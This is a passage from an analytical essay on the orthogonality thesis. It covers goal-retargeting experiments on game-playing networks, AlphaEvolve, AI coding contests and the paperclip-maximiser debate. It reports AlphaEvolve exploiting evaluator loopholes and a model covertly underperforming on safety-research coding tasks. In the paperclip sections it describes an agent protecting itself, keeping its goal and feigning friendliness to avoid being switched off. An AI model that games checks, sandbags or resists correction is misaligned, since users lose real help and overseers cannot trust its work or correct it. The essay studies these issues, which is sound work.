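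The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner, and placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit. The network must therefore track cheese through more than the 11 channels, which fits shard theory's prediction that no single edit would fully redirect it.

It is also doubtful whether the edits gave the network a new goal. It seems to have still been seeking cheese, and the edits only changed where it registered the cheese. A stronger test would make the network seek something other than cheese or the corner, such as the longest dead end.

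### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off that search to find out whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself. Without the search, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches.

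Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not. They focused on the third move of each solution, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately, so they could look for information about that move on the square where the piece would land.

A simple probe, a small program trained to read the network's internal state, identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a network with random settings.

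To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position and copied the resulting internal values for one square into the network's calculation for the original puzzle. In one layer, doing this for the third move's landing square typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved had less than a third of that effect on the log odds. They also found a component that carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the effect of setting just one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, was at least equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent.

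This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice. But Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles, and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers alternatives and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

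*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead. This complicates retargeting a search, because those preferences would remain after the target had changed. Jenner and colleagues did not try to give the network another goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target square. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner or world model. They trained probes on the agent's internal state to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave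 it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the agent's plan, and the map became more accurate if the agent had extra time before moving.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's internal state to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. Edits to the last of the agent's three layers made it walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded in 27.8 per cent of attempts for walking and 4.1 per cent for pushing. The agent still solved the puzzle in every successful attempt, so the edits had changed its route but not its goal.

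In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) came closer to editing a goal. On difficult levels, their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3 per cent of the time on average. Their attempts to change which target the agent would fill next worked only 4.6 per cent of the time, or 13.2 per cent under the most generous scoring. The network may not store its next target in any one place, or the probe may have missed it, since the probe was much worse at predicting the next target than box directions.

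Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later described in detail how the plan forms, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found channels in which a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets, and extends them one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

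Clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold these paths cut the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that maintain and extend its paths. Strengthening them too much made its plans chaotic. Four other networks, trained separately, had developed similar mechanisms.

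The network's choice of path differs slightly from what its training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, which favoured the shortest path, but the network tends to choose whichever path connects first. That is normally the shortest. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly completed paths, each two squares from the end, it chose the 13-step path over the 7-step one.

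They conclude that mesa-optimisers that pursue goals exist. The 2024 study had tentatively found no sign that the network evaluates rival plans before choosing one, but the competition between paths now looks like a simple way of doing this. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Its goal seems to lie mainly in the connections that start paths at target squares.

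An engineer could test Wentworth's proposal directly by altering those connections so that paths start at some other feature of the board, such as the corners, and seeing whether the network pushes boxes there. If it did, the same planner would be working toward a goal it had never been trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report such an experiment. The results on larger boards show that the planner can handle harder problems, but the goal was the same on every board.

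### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, but it may prepare for later words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) warns that reading a future word from a model's internal state does not prove that the model is planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its later outputs even though it plans nothing. For the model to be planning, its representation of the later word must also affect what it writes before that word, as when a representation of "apple" causes it to write "an" instead of "a". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is merely compatible with planning from information that causes the later output.

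Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found causal evidence in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, it represented words that could end that line. When the researchers replaced the planned word with another, the model usually ended the line with the new word and changed the earlier words to fit.

This comes closer to swapping a target than the long routes in Sokoban do, because the new word changed the line's ending as well as the words leading up to it. But the model was trained on lines ending in all sorts of words, so its training had already prepared it well to reach the new ending. A search that accepts any word as its target may still be unable to accept a different kind of goal.

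## Language models: a goal given as a score or in words

A user can give a language model a new goal by describing it in the prompt or by supplying a program that scores the model's attempts. Neither method requires retraining the model or editing its internal state, so a finished model has orthogonality at run time for every goal that it pursues well. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, models now pursue an extremely wide range of goals well. There is much less evidence about goals whose results nobody can check. One recent model also did worse on the same coding work when researchers described the work as safety research.

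### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. The user supplies instructions in ordinary language, a simple program to start from, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. The evaluator is the objective function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, describes the loop that follows:

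1. AlphaEvolve selects some of the programs it has stored and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. AlphaEvolve stores the best ones that work, while keeping the collection varied, and starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with the puzzle of joining 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. Each of the 1,225 pairs of points can be linked or not, so there are 2¹²²⁵, or roughly 10³⁶⁹, possible networks. Hill climbing would add or remove one link at a time and often get stuck at a network that no single change improves.

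AlphaEvolve instead searches among programs that generate networks. A short program can generate the best network, which has 175 links, but many of the networks where hill climbing gets stuck may have no short program. Searching among programs therefore favours simple solutions, much like the prior that gives more weight to functions with short programs.

A request to a language model takes far longer than adding a link to a network, so AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for networks instead of evolving the networks directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best network found so far. A single request can then start a search through millions of candidates. The programs that do best early on tend to make broad changes, while later ones tend to make fine adjustments. Some evolved programs might call a SAT solver.

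The no-free-lunch theorem is no obstacle to this design, because the language model can read a description of the problem before it proposes anything.

### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a first test on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions.

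Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. The system found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses, cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two four-by-four tables of numbers with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48, even for complex numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system designed only for problems of this kind, had improved on Strassen's method for tables of that size only in binary arithmetic. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AlphaEvolve used newer technology. But AlphaEvolve's result is a counterexample to the idea, which Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate with AlphaFold, that systems built for one task perform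 best.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one of the easier problems, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model failed to find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem.

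AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code using thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, could evolve only 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source imitator that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

By May 2026 people had applied AlphaEvolve to a much wider range of objectives. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists these among others:

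| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Finding workable settings for a power grid | success rate up from 14% to over 88% |
| Designing circuits for a quantum computer | errors 10 times lower |
| Planning a logistics company's routes | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |

The list contains only successes, so it is evidence of range but not of reliability. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers and later added that it became generally available in July 2026.

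### Scores that give little guidance

Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as applicable to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can verify, but Georgiev and colleagues write that it is "not a general-purpose solver" even for mathematics. AlphaEvolve mainly looks for objects with good numerical properties. For the Swedish tour, it would find a short route but not prove that no shorter one exists.

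AlphaEvolve also works best when the score rises gradually as a candidate improves. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than with the number of cylinders that touch, although both scores express the same goal. Counting gives two cylinders that are a millimetre apart the same score as two that are a metre apart.

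A scoring function that works better for the search can express the goal less accurately. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Like AIXI with a photograph in front of its camera, AlphaEvolve maximises the number it receives, even if the result isn't what its user wanted.

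Choosing a good score can therefore take most of the effort. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they had seen some results.

Hints in ordinary language can matter as much as the score. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, the system at first left out only about q log q points. When the researchers ran the experiment again and mentioned that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately came much closer to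 that size and eventually reached it.

If q is 10,201 and we ignore constant factors, the hint raised the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million. It was useful because it gave the system information about how much better it could do, without changing the goal or the measure of success. AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts in the problem, so some of its apparent generality comes from the people who set it up.

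### A new scoring rule at every contest

Programming contests test this ability under stricter conditions, because the contestants don't choose the objective. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs heuristic contests in which everyone gets the same new optimisation problem with its own scoring rule. Contestants write programs that score as highly as possible within a time limit. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) sets one problem and uses different test cases for the provisional scores and the final ranking, so a program can't win by storing good answers to the provisional cases.

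In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in AtCoder's heuristics world final after working entirely on its own for ten hours, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The winner, Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5 per cent more points, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

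An AI agent first won one of the regular heuristic contests in December 2025. The agent, entered by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, beat all 804 human contestants in four hours. The problem was to plan 500 steps of production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. A simple method that always picks the most immediately profitable upgrade undervalues a machine that isn't running yet. The agent avoided this by scoring idle machines as if they were already productive. It also tried large changes to the whole plan, which helped it escape plans that small changes could not improve.

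The agent cost about $1,300 to run and made 4,773 requests to language models from OpenAI and Google. It did not do as well in every contest, and its results over all the contests it had entered gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among active human contestants. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the apple problem, thought that people were still better at the part that required insight from experiments, but that the agent made up for this with an overwhelming number of trials.

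The 2026 world final, in July, was much more one-sided. The organisers chose a heuristic problem that they expected to favour people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

The next day the system entered the algorithm division, where programs must find exact answers efficiently. It solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. An OpenAI researcher quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which was about to go on general sale, with a little extra software that let it use more computing power.

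These systems write a new specialised optimiser for each scoring rule, so they are general optimisers in the same way as the program that builds route indexes. Changing the goal takes a few hours of computing.

This is a serious problem for Millidge's argument that full generality would take an impractical amount of resources. Millidge was thinking of agents that store a policy for one goal. A language model learns programming during training, before it is given a goal, and that knowledge is useful for nearly any scoring rule. However, contest organisers pick problems on which a good programmer can make progress within hours or days. A problem like the safe with 20 settings would make a poor contest, because every entry would score zero.

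### Open problems stated in words

A scoring program rates each of a system's attempts. In its 2026 work on open mathematical problems, OpenAI mostly stated the goal in words instead of using such a program. In August the company announced that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, its next major language model, had solved ten major problems. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at an existing model's prices. The company had also tried other major problems without success.

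On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had asked to solve about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that most came from a single prompt to provide a full solution even if the problem was open. The results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking by importance.

OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of the problems. Successful attempts averaged about three hours of computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. Other results concerned operator algebras, statistical physics and the theory of computation.

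The range of subjects and the lack of special preparation are impressive. The model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, which is a very high rate for problems that had defeated mathematicians. However, it accepted about 4,000 goals and achieved only a minority of them within the effort OpenAI allowed. A language model can easily accept a goal stated in words, but this is little evidence of whether it can reach that goal.

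The release also shows how much a system gains by reading its objective. A score for complete proofs would be 1 for a correct proof and 0 for any other. AlphaEvolve struggles with scores of this kind, and a black-box method can only guess. The model did not have to guess, because it understood the problem and could check each step of an argument before continuing. Mowshowitz notes from its records of reasoning that it spent much of its effort on verification.

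### Goals without a reliable check

All 4,000 problems required the same kind of result, a correct mathematical argument. People can check such an argument step by step, and a computer did so in Lean for many of the October results. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group of papers without Lean proofs.

Checking answers also matters during training. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the rapid progress in mathematics partly to answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. If this is correct, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well the same methods would work for goals such as a just settlement of a family dispute, because training gets a weaker signal and nobody can reliably pick out the best of a thousand attempts.

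Mathematics has goals of this kind. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post attacking the October release, argues that mathematicians reward one another for solving problems, but that solved problems are only a proxy for the new understanding they really want. It also calls the papers badly organised and hard to read. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already published a letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject.

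A Lean proof settles whether a theorem is true, but a mathematician may read it without understanding why. No program can score how much understanding a proof provides. People can judge this, so the goal is still achievable, but they disagree with one another and can read only a few proofs a day. If their judgements became the score, a system might learn to write proofs that only seem enlightening.

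Language model developers have a similar difficulty with one of their goals, building models they can trust. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that trusting a model means knowing how it will behave in every situation it might meet. No one can test them all, so OpenAI relies on proxies and studies how well they predict behaviour in other situations.

The shortage of checks also biases the evidence about general optimisers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that admits only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that AI systems can be tested on a large scale without people reading each proof. Contests and benchmarks need clear scoring, so they mostly measure performance on the goals that suit language models best. The evidence that models can pursue a vast range of goals is strong for goals with a check, but for others it consists mainly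 of human opinions about the results.

### The same work for a different purpose

Even where a check exists, a model's performance can depend on what the work appears to be for. In November 2026 OpenAI reported an experiment with pairs of coding tasks, which the Chinese site IT之家 describes in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Both tasks in a pair used technically identical code. OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version presented the work as research on AI safety and the other as research on AI capabilities.

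GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both. Astra usually kept working on the safety version without openly refusing, so a user could have concluded that the task was too difficult.

OpenAI looked for an explanation by leaving out certain attempts and measuring the gap again:

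| Attempts left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning included a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning included any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The drop is therefore closely associated with ethical doubts, even brief ones that did not lead to a stated decision. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Jessica Taylor, the critic of orthogonality, examined the open refusals. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Taylor describes a reluctance to help with work that looks dangerous on the surface, such as developing ways to break into computer systems. Safety researchers do such work to find weaknesses before others do.

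The last row of the table does not prove that the doubts caused the drop. Doubts were probably more common on the most dangerous-looking tasks, so removing attempts with doubts also changes the mix of tasks. But the pairs are a strong test, because the code and the standard of success were the same. Since Astra did better on the capabilities version, a lack of skill can't explain the gap.

This is evidence against the idea that a finished model will apply its full ability to any goal a user gives it. By Armstrong's working definition of having a goal, Astra did not fully adopt the goals it received, because its earlier training had left it with inclinations of its own. The result does not count against orthogonality in design, because Sol had no such gap, so a capable model can work equally well for both purposes.

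### Whether training can install a chosen goal

Developers could try to replace a model's inclinations by training it further. If a goal were a separate module, as in Taylor's equation for the strong form of the thesis, they could install a new one and leave everything else alone. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of examples changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects, casts doubt on whether goals can be replaced separately. For instance, a model trained only to give bad medical advice might also begin to give harmful answers about money.

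In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, since the same training damages some answers much more than others. They varied the training schedule, hoping a model would learn the narrow task just as well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example.

They also found that a model's state before the training helps to predict the training's effect. From the original model's internal activity as it read a question, they could predict how well aligned the retrained model's answer would be. The training also changed internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways for the training questions and for unrelated ones. This suggests that the effect spreads because the training alters something the model uses for many subjects, and that what it alters depends on what the model had already learned.

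According to IT之家, Astra's performance gap was close to zero early in one stage of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as that stage went on. OpenAI had not intended this and did not find the exact cause. In one experiment, the company worked out how a set of examples from another stage of training had changed the network's settings, and the gap disappeared when it subtracted that change from the finished model.

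Together, these findings count against the idea that a goal is a separate module, and they fit Belrose and Pope's doubts about a goal slot. A developer who trains a model to want one thing may change several other things it wants. But the findings don't show that some goals are impossible to install by training. Zhang and colleagues searched only a limited set of training schedules, and a developer could add examples of the desired behaviour on other subjects. Astra's case suggests that an unwanted inclination can sometimes be removed without retraining the model from scratch.

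The findings do cast doubt on how easily a developer can install a goal precisely. The more unusual the combination of values a developer wants, the less the model's earlier training will help fill in the details, and the more examples the developer may have to supply.

### Goals that people might plausibly have

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* proposed a limit on the goals such models can pursue. The commenter argued that foundation models, which learn from very large and varied collections of data, are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that data, which in practice means any goal a human might plausibly have. The commenter thought this was most true before developers trained a model with rewards for its results, but guessed that some of the flexibility would survive.

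There is good reason to expect something like this, because human writing is full of advice on how to win lawsuits, grow tomatoes and prove theorems, and a model trained on it learns methods for those goals. It contains much less advice for goals that nobody has. The link that Zhang and colleagues found between a model's earlier state and the effects of retraining also suggests that models take on some combinations of values more easily than others.

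But the plausibility of a goal is only a rough guide to performance. Before December 2025, probably no one had wanted to maximise the output of a 500-step hierarchy of apple machines. The winning agent did well anyway, because the problem combined familiar elements such as investment, delay and compound growth. If human data set a limit, it seems to apply more to the elements of a goal than to the whole goal. A few sentences can combine familiar elements into far more goals than people have ever pursued.

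A plausible goal doesn't guarantee success either. Many people want to make AI safer, yet Astra did worse when the work had that purpose. Mathematicians have wanted solutions to all the problems on OpenAI's list, and the model failed at most of them. AlphaEvolve did better or worse with the same goal depending on whether the score rewarded near misses. The difficulty in these cases came from the model's tendencies, the problem itself and the form of the score, respectively, rather than from an unusual goal.

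OpenAI's paired tasks suggest a more direct test. Researchers could keep the code and grading the same and vary only the stated purpose, from an ordinary one to one that no person has ever had. If a model completed fewer items for the strange purposes, and its reasoning contained no ethical doubts, the commenter's limit would be real. If it did equally well, the limit would come from what the work requires rather than its purpose.

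## The paperclip maximiser: would a strange goal make an agent less capable?

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It is the best-known example of an agent with a purpose that no person has ever had. The goal is simple and easy to make progress on, but it seems pointless to humans. This makes the example a good test of the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. If having a pointless goal made an agent worse at science or planning, the strong form would be false.

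### Being paid for paperclips and wanting them

In Yudkowsky's example, aliens pay people for paperclips, so people would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a lot. Arbital adds that people wouldn't forget to harvest food, since they could see that eating helps them make more paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same two questions, so it should be able to plan at least as well.

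The comparison fails if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by never noticing how pointless they are, and whatever stopped it from noticing also made it less intelligent. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not have this handicap. Yudkowsky accepts that such a handicap would refute the strong form.

He sees no reason to expect a blind spot, because both of the agent's questions are about facts. Hume noticed that statements about what is differ in kind from statements about what ought to be. An agent can find out that a plan yields a million paperclips without deciding whether paperclips are good. On this view, the maximiser considers only which action leads to the most paperclips, so it has no mistaken opinion about value for better reasoning to correct.

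*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that Hume's distinction is convincing for an agent's final goal but not for the process of pursuing it. Arbital acknowledges a related gap, which is that an agent with limited time needs some way to rank the experiments it could run and the questions it could think about. Arbital answers that the final goal can supply the ranking.

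Suppose a maximiser has 100 days left and makes 1,000 paperclips a day. If it stops for 20 days to study metallurgy, it will make 2,000 a day afterwards. Studying raises its total from 100,000 to 160,000, so it studies, even though it has no curiosity. With only 30 days left, studying would lower the total from 30,000 to 20,000, so it wouldn't study. The same kind of calculation can lead it to protect itself, or to act friendly towards people who could switch it off.

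Nobody can foresee which research will be useful, but this doesn't give a curious agent an advantage over a sufficiently intelligent maximiser, which would know that open-ended research helps it make more paperclips. This argument is weaker for an agent that is still learning. If it can't yet work out what is useful, it may do better by valuing useful things directly. DreamerV3, for example, found diamonds with the help of rewards for logs and pickaxes.

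Arbital also considers whether such arguments prove too much. There are so many possible minds that some presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but nobody would conclude that this belief is compatible with great intelligence. The argument about research separates the two cases, because a false belief about addition spoils a maximiser's plans and a wish for paperclips does not. For example, a maximiser that orders steel for two machines and then for two more needs to know that it has four machines to supply.

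### Why the maximiser would keep its goal

An agent that can redesign itself could also redesign its goal. Yudkowsky argues that it normally wouldn't, because it would use its current goal to decide whether to accept a new one. In his example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and expects that they would if he took it.

The maximiser reasons in the same way. Suppose it expects to make 10 billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and only a million if it rewrites itself to care about human welfare. It is still a paperclip maximiser when it makes the choice, so it picks the option with more paperclips and keeps its goal.

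The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent agent couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier aim. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) recalls answering that an agent that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. Häggström concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

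The argument also leaves open whether a maximiser could protect its goal. Even an agent that refused every pill might change its goal by accident while rewriting its own code. Researchers have designed formal models of agents that keep their goals through such rewrites, and Arbital reports that all of these models allow any choice of goal. As of early 2017, however, the computing time of the most advanced ones grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size n took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, one of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 10 about 10³⁰⁸. The models therefore support the claim that stable agents with any goal exist as mathematical objects, but provide little evidence about whether efficient ones do.

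Some critics of Yudkowsky's case say that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not exist, which contradicts Bostrom's thesis if the same reasoning applies to enough other goals. Others say that it could not be as efficient as its rivals, which contradicts only the strong form. Others say that one is unlikely to arise or to last, which is compatible with both Bostrom's thesis and the strong form.

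### Whether a superintelligence would see that paperclips are pointless

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI could escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers every ability that people have. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has. They argue that general intelligence includes ethical reasoning, so a machine with more of it than any human would realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal.

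Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks its design may affect how often it would do so. But reflection would rarely change the goal, because the agent would judge every alternative by how many paperclips it would lead to.

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a superintelligent Go player would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. According to Häggström, the machine can consider the idea about promises, but whether it accepts the idea depends on whether it is true, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims. The idea is false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" and keeping the promise doesn't change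 the number of wins. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree that the idea is true and still not care.

Ethical knowledge would stop the machine only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts this combination but doesn't rule it out. Arbital rejects the third condition because designs such as AIXItl would not change their goals whatever they learned, although someone could still hold that every mind that can be built in practice would be moved to act morally.

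Arbital argues that refusing to call an agent with such a silly goal "intelligent" makes no practical difference if the agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star.

A milder argument doesn't assume that moral truths exist. An agent that improves itself has to settle some philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational choice to follow when others threaten it. The skill that helps it answer them might also lead it to revise its goals. Taylor writes in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that people who think longer about ethics are more likely to accept some surprising conclusions, such as that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious. They notice symmetries that others miss and adjust their values to fit. Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't mind pain that falls on a Tuesday, might likewise drop the exception once he saw that Tuesdays are nothing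 special.

But an agent that sees its goal is arbitrary has a reason to change it only if it dislikes arbitrary goals, as many people do. A paperclip maximiser need not dislike them. Häggström suggests that humans are flexible about their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. The human evidence is also weak, since people who spend years on ethical puzzles are unusual and may have been open to odd conclusions from the start.

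A sceptical commenter on Arbital argues more cautiously that some preferences limit an agent's power. If an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it has no money left. The commenter suspects that there are more mathematical restrictions of this kind that nobody has found yet. If defenders of the thesis respond by excluding each problematic goal as it is found, their claim becomes true by definition.

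According to the reply on the page, excluding circular preferences leaves the practical conclusions intact, because paperclip maximisers and friendly machines both remain possible. That is fair for this one restriction, but it can't rule out a future theorem that excludes more goals. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a picture in which an agent's goal might change as the agent reflects, until it settles at a resting point. The orthogonality thesis implies that almost every goal is a resting point, while the view that all minds converge on one morality implies that there is only one. If the number lies in between, designers could still influence the result by choosing the agent's initial goal.

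### How much efficiency would count as success

Christiano's doubts are about efficiency. In an exchange on 28 December 2015, Yudkowsky asked whether the thesis would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano (2015) had assumed a stricter standard, under which any gap in efficiency shrinks towards zero as the agents become more sophisticated. If 50 per cent efficiency was enough, he would call the thesis very likely, but he still thought 99 per cent confidence was far too high.

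He also pointed out that the thesis has to hold for other goals too, and thought that human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the exception. Most of the plausible ways for the thesis to fail would therefore be bad news, because they would put an AI that shared human values at a disadvantage.

Christiano listed several possible sources of inefficiency in a longer comment on Arbital. One is that an agent's goal may have to shape how its parts work. The thesis, taken literally, seems to require that large parts of an agent's thinking have little to do with its goal. A company's accountants can do the same work whether it sells paperclips or staples, but the people who design its machines can't. If minds are similar, a complicated goal takes more resources, because more parts of the agent need a copy of it.

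Suppose an agent devotes only a billionth of its memory to its goal. If describing the goal takes 1,000 bits, the agent has room for one copy in every trillion bits of memory, and any smaller part has to work without one. With a 10,000-bit goal, it has room for one copy in every ten trillion. The agent could instead store a short pointer to the goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope". But if the pointer is still longer than the simplest possible goal, an agent with the simplest goal keeps a small advantage.

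Competition inside the agent is another source of inefficiency. A powerful mind might contain many processes, some of which become better at spreading through the mind than at serving its goal. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep suppressing these processes, whereas an agent that only wanted to expand its influence might let them change freely. Christiano notes that the second agent's advantage could disappear if every agent has to suppress such processes to function at all.

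He offered these as examples rather than predictions. His main point, which did not depend on them, was that nobody understands advanced agents well enough to be so confident. That is a good reason to doubt the strong form, but not to believe it is false.

### What a small loss of efficiency would cost

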